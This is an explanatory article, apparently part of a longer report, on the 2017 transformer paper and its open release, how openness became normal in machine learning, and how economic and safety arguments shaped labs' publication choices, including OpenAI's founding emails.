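# The open publication of the transformer and the origins of today's frontier AI labs

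## What can be published about an AI model, and what each part allows others to do

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the kind of software behind most current artificial intelligence. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which described a new system for machine translation. Anyone with an internet connection could read how the system worked and download the code. Google's Gemini runs on a descendant of that design, and so do ChatGPT and Claude, which are made by Google's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic.

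A machine-learning result has several parts, and an organisation can disclose some of them and keep the rest private. How much Google gave away depends on which parts it disclosed.

### Networks, weights and tokens

A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure that passes numbers through layers of simple units to produce other numbers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them automatically. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output was from the right answer, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned from its data. The larger of the two main translation models in the 2017 paper had 213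 million weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Swiss public universities that has 70 billion and is not among the largest.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, the units into which software first cuts the text. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, use the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Cutting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and long documents become unmanageable. Cutting it into words gives seven, but then the model needs an enormous vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. In practice developers use common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and frequent short words get tokens of their own. For each position in a text, the model estimates how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text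 is the product of these estimates:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". To produce new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A chatbot produces text the same way, but its model has been trained further to favour answers people rate highly.

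Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the recurrent network, whose best-known form is the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and updates a running summary after each one. The summary after the tenth token depends on the summary after the ninth, so the network cannot process the tenth token until it has finished the first nine. This slows training considerably, because developers train on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do many calculations at once. A recurrent layer needs 50 consecutive steps to process a 50-token sentence, no matter how many processors are available.

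The transformer's core operation, attention, computes for each position in a text a weighted average of information from other positions. During training, a GPU can do this for all positions at the same time instead of one after another, though the model still writes new text one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

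### From the idea to the know-how

A competent group outside Google that wanted to reproduce or improve on this result might have only the idea that attention might replace recurrence altogether instead of assisting it. Someone could explain that idea in a sentence of conversation. It would give the group a direction, and knowing that it had worked would remove much of the risk of trying it. The group would still have nearly all the work to do. According to a footnote in the transformer paper, after Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, his colleagues designed and built the first models, tested "countless model variants" and rewrote the original code.

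A paper adds the design, with equations, the dataset, the hardware and results against rival systems. A skilled group can write its own program from these, though it may have to guess in places. Phuong and Hutter, of Google's sister lab DeepMind, complained that many papers in the field describe changes to earlier models only in loose prose. Five years after the transformer appeared, they knew of no published pseudocode for it, meaning a compact, complete, step-by-step statement of the algorithm, so they wrote their own in about 50 lines. They conceded that papers may be detailed enough for practitioners, and researchers had indeed produced many variants of the transformer in those five years despite whatever the paper left out.

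Training a good model requires the right settings, or hyperparameters, as well as the design. These include how many layers the network has, how fast the weights change, and how long training lasts. When Vaswani and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, the model's translation score on their development data fell from 25.8 to 24.6. That drop is larger than the same model's lead of about 0.9 points over the best earlier system, which was measured on a different test set. A group with the right design and one wrong setting might therefore have concluded that the transformer was no better than earlier systems.

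*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines what each component of a model allows an outsider to do. Finding good settings means training many models and discarding most of them. The paper points out that a group that obtains the settings can skip this expensive search and train a better model for the same money.

Published training code lets another group rerun the whole process from raw data to finished model, if it has the data and the computers. Inference code, which runs a model after training, is less useful to outside developers because they can easily write it themselves or have a chatbot write it. Vaswani and colleagues ended their paper with a link to the code they had used for training and evaluation.

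In 2017, other groups could easily get the data the Google team used, a standard public collection of translated sentences with about 4.5 million pairs for English and German. General-purpose models are trained on far more data. The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens. A group that receives such a dataset can examine what went into the model and, if it also has the training code and a supercomputer, train its own version.

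A model's weights are the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the code that specifies its structure) can run the model or fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purposes) at a tiny fraction of the original cost. They benefit from the original developer's data, staff and computing power without having to pay for them.

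There are limits to what others can do with published weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that even running the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise. (Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, wrote the framework together.) They also acknowledge that nobody can repeat the training from the weights alone, without the datasets and training code. But weights are easy to copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and a week later they had leaked onto the public internet.

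The remaining part is practical know-how, which papers rarely include. Seger and colleagues call it tacit knowledge and judge it often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models. For example, an engineer who has trained large networks before will recognise why a training run has become unstable and know what to change. An outside organisation can gain this knowledge by hiring such engineers or by making the same mistakes at its own expense.

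None of these parts includes computers, so what others can do with them also depends on the computing power they have. Training the transformer took eight GPUs three and a half days, which was probably within the means of a good university department in 2017. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of the resources needed for a leading system today at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. If a complete recipe for such a system were published, only a small number of companies and states could use it directly at first.

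More people would be able to afford a given level of performance over time, because its price falls. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train. By September 2022, an equally powerful model was, in theory, available for $450,000.

### Publishing a method and releasing a model

People use the word "open" for very different kinds of disclosure. In software, "open source" has had a fixed meaning since 1998. Anyone may view, use, modify and share the source code, under a licence that meets ten criteria. The term fits AI models badly because weights and data are not source code. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source in 2023, and anyone could download it, but the licence excluded commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train other language models.

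White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) try to clear this up in *The Model Openness Framework* by separating completeness from openness. They judge completeness by which of 17 components a developer has released, and use "openness" only for whether the licences allow free use.

For the transformer, the more important distinction is between publishing a method, which tells others how to build models of a certain kind, and releasing a model, which gives them one already built. An organisation can do either without the other. DeepMind published a paper about its language model Chinchilla in 2022 but kept the model private. According to Xu and colleagues, developers of the strongest downloadable models typically publish the weights without the data, code and recipes behind them. The accurate term for such a model is "open-weight". A technical paper often accompanies the release, but *Openness in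 AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes these papers as typically insufficient for replicating the model. Apertus is one of the few projects to release the weights, data, code and recipes, including intermediate versions of the weights, but its developers acknowledge that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones.

Someone who downloads a model's weights has a working model at once and can adapt it, but its general ability stays roughly the same. Someone who reads about a method may need months of work and a great deal of money to produce a working model, but can use the method to build larger and better models than the inventors did, and use it again for the next generation. Tse and colleagues point out that published weights cannot be taken back, and this applies at least as strongly to published ideas.

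Scales of openness usually measure access to models, so they can leave out the published methods behind them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed through cloud access to fully open. A fully closed model may still depend on methods that its developer read about for free. Most leading models today, open or closed, are transformers.

In 2017 Google disclosed a method in unusual detail, publishing the idea, the paper, the settings and the code, with public data to try them on. That was generous even for a field with strong habits of sharing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that researchers and labs often left out the models, data or source code that others would need for a straightforward replication.

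The frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now all use the method. As of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. How far did one open paper make these labs possible, given that other researchers were already experimenting with attention and might have found the same design on their own? If a company made an equally important discovery today, when AI systems can do far more than translate sentences, would it be right to publish it?

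## How open publication became normal in machine learning, 2000 to 2016

When the Google team put the transformer paper online in 2017, they followed a fairly new habit that most machine-learning researchers already had of sharing good results this way. In 2000 the field's leading journal charged for access, and authors could wait up to a year to see their work in print. Over the next 16 years academics made publication free and fast, and companies joined in, partly for different reasons.

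### The editors who left their journal

The Dutch publisher Kluwer owned the field's leading journal, *Machine Learning*, and charged universities $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120. In 2000 Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded a free competitor, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Its unpaid editors put accepted papers online immediately, and authors kept their copyright. Kaelbling told the Boston Globe in 2001 that she and her colleagues cared only about having readers.

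Forty members of the *Machine Learning* editorial board, about two-thirds of the total, resigned in support of the new journal in October 2001. Jordan (2001) made their letter public in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories argued that authors, who received none of the subscription money, should at least expect a journal to distribute their work as widely as possible. Kluwer's fees instead cut the field off from a potentially much larger community of researchers around the world. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed.

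The journal's editor, Robert Holte, replied within a week. In *Machine Learning journal* (2001), he insisted that its articles were already "universally electronically accessible" and that authors could now give copies to students and colleagues. This did not really answer the complaint about the price. He made a better argument to the Globe, that a journal needs a record of good, highly cited papers before it can be called a flagship, however famous its editors are. Shai Ben-David, who stayed on the old board, worried that the editors of an online journal with no page limit would be tempted to accept weak papers.

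JMLR quickly overcame both objections. In the 2002 Journal Citation Reports, a standard ranking based on citations, it came first among 74 journals in artificial intelligence.

The two sides argued about who should be able to read published research. Neither Holte nor the forty signatories suggested that some results might be better left unpublished, and in 2001 there was little reason to.

### Preprints, public reviews and shared code

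Peer review delays publication even in a free journal. Researchers avoided this delay by posting preprints, which are papers shared before peer review, on a website called arXiv. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 so that his colleagues could exchange drafts, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in large numbers in the 2010s. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not referee it, so a paper can be online within days. A preprint also carries a date, which gives researchers in a crowded field a strong reason to publish early, because they can show that they had an idea first.

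Bengio and Yann LeCun, another neural-network researcher, built a conference around this way of working. At the first International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2013, authors posted their papers on arXiv, reviewers published their reports on a public website, and anyone could add comments. That same year, JMLR agreed to publish a special issue of ICLR papers. Attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, reached the field this way. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio posted their paper on using it for translation in September 2014, so other groups had eight months to work on the idea before the paper was presented at ICLR in May 2015.

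Researchers also began to share the code behind their papers. In 2007, JMLR opened a section for open-source software, which gave authors publication credit for their programs. University groups released free general tools for building neural networks, including Theano from Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley.

Shared benchmarks made the results comparable. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring. The best known of this period was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with an annual competition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network whose five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Because every team used the same images, an easier test could not explain the gap. Krizhevsky released his code, and within a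 year or two most serious competitors were using similar networks.

All of this made it easier to build on new results. A student with a decent graphics processor could read a preprint the week it came out, download the data and often the code, and try to improve on the result.

### What outsiders built from Google's MapReduce paper

Companies usually don't depend on publishing for their profits the way professors depend on it for their careers. If a company publishes a useful method, its competitors may soon use it, as Google learned early with a system called MapReduce.

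Google had to run calculations over billions of web pages, so its programmers had to divide each job among hundreds or thousands of machines and allow for some of them failing partway through. In December 2004 two Google engineers, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, published a paper on a system that did this automatically. The programmer writes only two short functions. To count how often each word occurs on the web, for example, the "map" function produces a pair, such as (apple, 1), for every word on a page. The system runs this function on many machines at once, each with its own share of the pages, and then sends all the pairs for "apple" to the same machine, where the "reduce" function adds up the ones. If a machine fails, the system gives its share to another. Dean and Ghemawat reported that about 1,800 machines could sort a terabyte of data in roughly 15 minutes.

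Google published its MapReduce paper but did not release the code. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building a free search engine called Nutch, wrote their own version from this paper and an earlier one on how Google stored its files. Yahoo, then Google's main rival in search, hired Cutting in 2006 and put a team of engineers on the project, which became known as Hadoop. By 2008, Yahoo was using it to prepare data for its search engine. Facebook also adopted it, and Amazon rented it out to customers.

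So a paper without code was enough for skilled outsiders to reproduce an important system in a year or two, and a direct competitor benefited. Google benefited too. In 2007 it joined IBM in giving universities access to computers running Hadoop, so that students would learn to program the way Google's engineers did. But Hadoop, not Google's version, became the standard outside the company. By 2015 Google was selling computing services to other businesses, and it began to offer them Hadoop because their programs ran on it.

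In November 2015 Google released the code for TensorFlow, its software for building and training neural networks, under a licence that let anyone use it, including competitors. If outsiders were going to have a system like this anyway, Google was better off if they had TensorFlow. New employees would arrive already knowing how to use it, and other people would find and fix some of its faults for free. The first public version ran on a single machine, and Google did not release the version that spread training over many machines until April 2016. Google kept its data and its computing centres, which a competitor would have found much harder to replace than the software.

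By this time the large companies were also competing for a small number of researchers, most of them from universities. In 2013 Google bought a tiny company that Hinton had set up with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, and in early 2014 it bought the London lab DeepMind. Facebook hired LeCun to start a research lab in December 2013, and he has said he took the job on condition that the lab would publish its work. DeepMind published its best results in *Nature*. A researcher could therefore move from a university to a company, earn several times as much and still build a public reputation. Fortune (2015) observed that the company labs often shared their work in papers, but that commercial interests ultimately guided the work.

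### Whether publishing pays

This account assumes that researchers care enough about publishing to choose an employer that allows it. If they do, such a company should be able to hire the same person for less money than one that doesn't.

Comparing salaries across companies will not show how much pay scientists give up to publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that a very able scientist is offered $90,000 by a company that lets her publish and $100,000 by one that doesn't, while a weaker scientist is offered $70,000 and $80,000 by the same two companies. If the abler scientist joins the first company and the weaker one joins the second, a comparison of their salaries will suggest that the company that allows publication pays $10,000 more, even though it offered each of them $10,000 less.

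Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by collecting job offers instead of salaries. Many of the postdoctoral biologists he studied had received several offers before accepting one, so he could compare what different employers would pay the same person. Offers that allowed more scientific work came with lower pay, even when he excluded offers from universities. The effect appeared only when he compared offers to the same scientist, as one would expect if the companies that allow more science also hire better scientists.

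*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, suggests that the discount varies a great deal from person to person. The scientists considered industry jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly for getting their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. But abler and better-trained scientists asked for more, and they were the kind of people the AI labs most wanted. Neither study covers machine learning, where salaries were rising much faster than in biology, so the effect there may have been much larger or smaller.

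Cheaper recruitment has to be set against the help that publication gives to competitors. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, give the example of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that profited from its discoveries in the 1970s, although Xerox earned back its investment, at least for a time, from inventions closer to its own business, such as the laser printer. Their model of the trade-off has two companies, of which only the first does research. Its payoff is:

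v₀ = Π₀(d₀, d₁) − φ(r₀) × d₀ − γ × r₀

Here r₀ is the amount of research the company does, and γ is the cost of each unit of research. The company does d₀ units of innovation and its rival does d₁. Each unit of the company's innovation costs φ, which falls as the company does more research. Π₀ is the company's profit from selling its products, which falls when the rival innovates more. The rival also learns from the company's research, so its costs fall too and it will usually innovate more. The company should therefore add research only while the saving on its own innovation exceeds the cost of the extra research plus the profit it loses to the rival.

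Arora and colleagues then looked for this pattern in 3,807 American manufacturing companies between 1980 and 2015. They matched these companies to about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents. They took a patent's citation of a company's paper as a sign that the inventors had used the research. As a check, they compared the citations with an older survey of laboratory directors. Companies whose patents cited more science had also reported using more of it.

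Companies with a larger stock of published papers tended to have higher market values. The association was stronger when a company's own patents drew on its papers and weaker when rivals' patents did. Companies also published more when they used their research themselves and less when rivals used it. These findings fit poorly with the idea that companies publish mainly to build a reputation. If they did, a citation from a rival would help a company by showing investors and recruits that its research was valuable.

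Some outside use of a company's research does the company no harm. Among companies with at least one cited paper, other companies' patents cited a company's research an average of 8.6 times a year, compared with 3.9 times for its own patents. When Arora and colleagues gave less weight to citations from companies that sold different products, the outside average fell to 3.1. However, the papers a company uses most are also the ones other companies use most. Papers cited by the company's own patents received an average of 1.1 outside citations, compared with 0.1 for its other papers.

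This may not apply to Google. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, although they tried to isolate the effect of rivals' research spending by using differences in state tax credits, which change that spending without making a scientific field more promising. Their sample includes only manufacturers, so it probably leaves out Google and Facebook. They also measure research by counting papers, so they cannot tell whether a company that publishes less is doing less research or doing just as much and keeping it secret, which is the central question for AI labs.

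Still, the trade-off seems to me the right way to think about what the companies did, and it explains why their openness was always conditional. Google's income came from advertising, so publishing a paper on translation did little harm to its business as long as nobody could turn the method into a product that competed with search. When that changed, the same trade-off favoured secrecy, and Google later restricted what its researchers could publish. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer similarly expect companies to shift spending away from research as they become more sensitive to rivals using it (*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, *American Economic Review*, 2021).

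### OpenAI's promise and Sutskever's email

OpenAI had no shareholders, so it should not have faced this trade-off. It announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and it would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish everything, but it listed no exceptions.

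OpenAI's founders had already discussed exceptions to openness in private. In June 2015, Altman wrote that he expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source, according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Three weeks before the launch, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders' emails became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. In May 2026 the court found that he had brought those claims too late and did not rule on whether they were true; other parts of the dispute continue, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

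The emails also show how much the founders thought about recruitment. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent." On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's lab. Facebook also published its research, so openness can't explain the difference, even though it resembles Stern's result on a much larger scale. OpenAI also offered stakes in start-ups and a mission that people believed in. Not everyone took a pay cut, since another researcher's offer from DeepMind was $250,000.

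On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that the essay was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. If that can happen, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first.

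Sutskever therefore wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

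In his email, Sutskever's only argument for sharing is that it helps recruitment. The founders may have had other reasons, since he wrote these few lines in answer to a particular objection. But the recruitment argument holds only as long as the best researchers insist on publishing, while his argument for secrecy grows stronger as the systems improve. When OpenAI (2024) published the email to defend itself against Musk, it left the remark about recruitment out of the quotation in its main text. The remark was in the email itself, and UPI (2024) quoted it.

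OpenAI disclosed some of the plan. In March 2016 its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drafted a reply to a fact-checker from the magazine *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In an early mission statement, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected to create formal processes for withholding some information in the long term.

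## The transformer paper of 2017: what it said and how it was released

The team at Google published the transformer, a new method for translating sentences, when OpenAI was eighteen months old. OpenAI later built its best-known models on the transformer.

Most translation systems of the time had an encoder, which turned the original sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which used these to write the translation one token at a time. Both were usually recurrent networks. Since 2014 many systems had used attention, which let the decoder draw on any part of the original sentence, but nearly all of them used it only to supplement a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues kept the encoder, the decoder and attention, and removed the recurrence.

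### One attention step by hand

The transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Each vector has 512 numbers in the paper's "base" model, the smaller of its two main models. At the start, the vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence. Attention changes it by mixing in information from the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

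To do this, the network multiplies each token's vector by three different grids of learned weights, which produces three shorter vectors that Vaswani and colleagues call the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, a token's query describes the information that would help to interpret it, its key describes the information it can supply, and its value is that information. Training adjusts the weights to improve the translations, and nobody sets these meanings by hand.

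For all the tokens together, the operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in each query or key. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (the table of keys with its rows turned into columns) compares every query with every key and gives each pair a score. Softmax turns each token's row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total.

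Suppose the tokens are "the", "tired" and "cat", and we want the new vector for "cat". Its query is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the keys and values are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| tired | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (10, 0) |

We compare the query with each key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For "tired", this gives (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 4. The score is 0 for "the" and 2 for "cat" itself. The keys have four entries, so we divide each score by √4 = 2, which gives 2 for "tired", 0 for "the" and 1 for "cat".

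For the softmax, e⁰ = 1, e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives shares of 0.090 for "the", 0.665 for "tired" and 0.245 for "cat". The output is the average of the three values, weighted by these shares:

0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (10, 0) ≈ (2.5, 6.7)

About two-thirds of the weight falls on "tired", so the new vector for "cat" now carries the information that this cat is tired.

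If we had not divided the scores by 2, "tired" would have received a share of 0.867 instead of 0.665. The effect is much larger in the real model, whose queries and keys have 64 entries. Vaswani and colleagues explain why in a footnote. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of two entries also has variance 1. A score is the sum of d_k such products, where d_k is the number of entries, so it has variance d_k and a typical size of √d_k, which is 8 in the real model. Two tokens whose scores differ by 8 receive shares in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. When one token has nearly the whole share, small changes to the scores barely change the output, so the training algorithm has little information about how to improve them. Dividing by √d_k brings the typical score back to about 1. The researchers only "suspect" that this is why unscaled attention works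 badly with long vectors.

### Heads, word order and masking

A single attention step produces one weighted average per token, but interpreting a verb may require information about both its subject and its object. The transformer therefore runs eight attention steps, called "heads", side by side, each with its own learned weights, and combines their outputs. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, so all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. In tests on development data, a model with one head scored 0.9 points lower than the model with eight, and a model with 32 heads scored 0.4 points lower. Pictures in the paper show that several heads had learned to link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase.

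Attention by itself takes no account of word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens, so each word would get the same vector in both. To prevent this, the network adds a second vector to each token's vector, which depends only on the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position in the sentence, and i selects a pair of entries in the vector. The values in the first pair repeat about every six tokens, and those in the last pair only after about 60,000. Each position therefore gets its own combination of values, just as each time has its own combination of hour and minute hands on a clock. Vaswani and colleagues also tried letting the network learn the position vectors and got nearly identical results. They kept the waves because these might work better on sentences longer than any in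 the training data.

After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network expands the vector x from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces any negative numbers with zero and shrinks the result to 512 again. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are learned weights. This network contains about two-thirds of the weights in each encoder layer. After both the attention step and the feed-forward step, the model adds the step's input back to its output and rescales the sum, so each step only has to compute a correction to its input. The encoder has six of these layers, one after another.

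The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention step. In that step, the queries come from the translation so far, and the keys and values come from the encoder, which is how the original sentence influences the translation.

During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once, so it could copy the next word instead of predicting it. Masking prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, later tokens receive no weight. In a masked version of the example above, the new vector for "tired" would average only "the" and "tired". The decoder can then learn to predict every word of a sentence in one pass, using only the words before each one.

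### Why it trains in parallel

The paper compares the transformer's layers with recurrent layers and with convolutional layers, which combine each token with its neighbours. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each vector and k is the number of neighbouring tokens a convolution covers. The numbers in brackets are for a 50-token sentence, with d = 512 and k = 3. These numbers leave out constant factors, so they allow only a rough comparison.

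| Type of layer | Amount of calculation | Consecutive steps | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d (1.3 million) | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | n × d² (13 million) | n (50) | n (50) |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² (39 million) | 1 | log_k(n) (about 4) |

"Self-attention" means attention among the tokens of a single text. For this sentence, self-attention needs about a tenth as much calculation as a recurrent layer. The number of consecutive steps matters more, though, because a GPU leaves most of its capacity unused when it works through a recurrent layer one token at a time.

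The last column concerns learning. If the first word of a sentence determines the correct form of the last, a recurrent network must carry that information through every step between them. Corrections during training must pass back through the same steps, and they tend to fade when there are many. In the transformer, any two tokens are one step apart.

Facebook's researchers were also trying to avoid recurrence. In May 2017 they published a strong translation system built on convolutional networks, which, like the transformer, train in parallel.

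Self-attention's drawback is the n² in the table, which means that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. With vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs less calculation than a recurrent layer below 512 tokens, but about ten times as much at 5,120. This growth hardly mattered for single sentences. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens in very long texts, and said they planned to investigate this approach.

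### The results and what they cost

The team trained its English-to-German models on the public set of 4.5 million sentence pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, a standard score that compares a machine's translation with one by a human. It counts how many of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also appear in the human version:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

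Here p₁ is the proportion of single words that match, p₂ the proportion of pairs, and so on. BP lowers the score of translations that are too short, and equals 1 otherwise. If 60% of the single words match, 35% of the pairs, 22% of the triples and 14% of the runs of four, the score with no penalty is about 28.4. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, not the percentage of correct sentences, so a good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the human one.

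The best earlier system, an ensemble that combined the predictions of several separately trained models, scored 26.36. The larger transformer scored 28.4 as a single model, with less than a third of the ensemble's estimated computation. The base model scored 27.3 after only 12 hours of training.

The English-to-French results are less clear. The larger model's score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text of the results section. The best earlier ensemble scored 41.29, so the larger model beat it only if the higher score is correct. Vaswani and colleagues report 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German in the abstract in the conference's own records, which apparently comes from an earlier version of the paper. The 41.0 may also be left over from an earlier version. In the later version's abstract, they claim a French record only among single models, which is true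 with any of the three scores.

The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would have cost roughly $1,000 to $1,700. The base model took 96 GPU-hours, which would have cost roughly $150 to $240.

These figures cover only the final training runs. The paper also reports 18 variations on the base model, such as different numbers of layers and attention heads. If each took about as long to train as the base model, together they needed about 1,700 more GPU-hours. The team also tried many variants it didn't report. Even if the whole project used fifty times as much computing as the final run, renting the hardware would have cost under $100,000, far less than the salaries of eight Google researchers.

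Among these variations, bigger models generally did better. The researchers wrote that this was "as expected" and did not elaborate. The base model has 65 million weights and scored 25.8 on the development data, while the larger one has 213 million and scored 26.4. These scores are lower than the final ones because they come from a different set of sentences.

The researchers also tested the transformer on a second task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With only 40,000 training sentences and very little tuning, it scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best system trained on the same data. This was some evidence that the design could do more than translate, and they ended the paper with plans to try it on images, audio and video.

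### Who built it

The paper lists its eight authors in random order as equal contributors, and a footnote describes what each of them did. Uszkoreit proposed dropping recurrence, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin then designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling by √d_k, the multiple heads and the wave-based position vectors. Niki Parmar built and tested many of the variants. Llion Jones wrote the team's first code and also worked on making the finished model run efficiently. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez then spent "countless long days" on a replacement for this code, called tensor2tensor, which greatly improved the results, according to the footnote. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

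At a 2024 NVIDIA panel, Jones recalled that the team had started "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better. This led them to the paper's title. Gomez said on the same panel that the team had wanted from "day zero" to build models that could handle every type of data, and had chosen the general name "transformer" for this reason. The plans in the paper's conclusion partly support him, though people easily exaggerate such ambitions after a success.

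### The release and the first copies

The preprint went online on 12 June 2017, and Google announced the tensor2tensor code a week later. On 31 August Uszkoreit explained the design for a wider audience on Google's research blog. In December the team presented the paper in Long Beach, California, at the field's largest conference, now known as NeurIPS.

People were studying the paper by Vaswani and colleagues before the conference. In July, a magazine by the company RSIP Vision explained the decoder layer by layer. One of the conference's three anonymous reviewers called the paper "the talk of the community" and wrote that many people were already trying to replicate it. The same reviewer judged that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel", and that the achievement was combining them and getting the details right.

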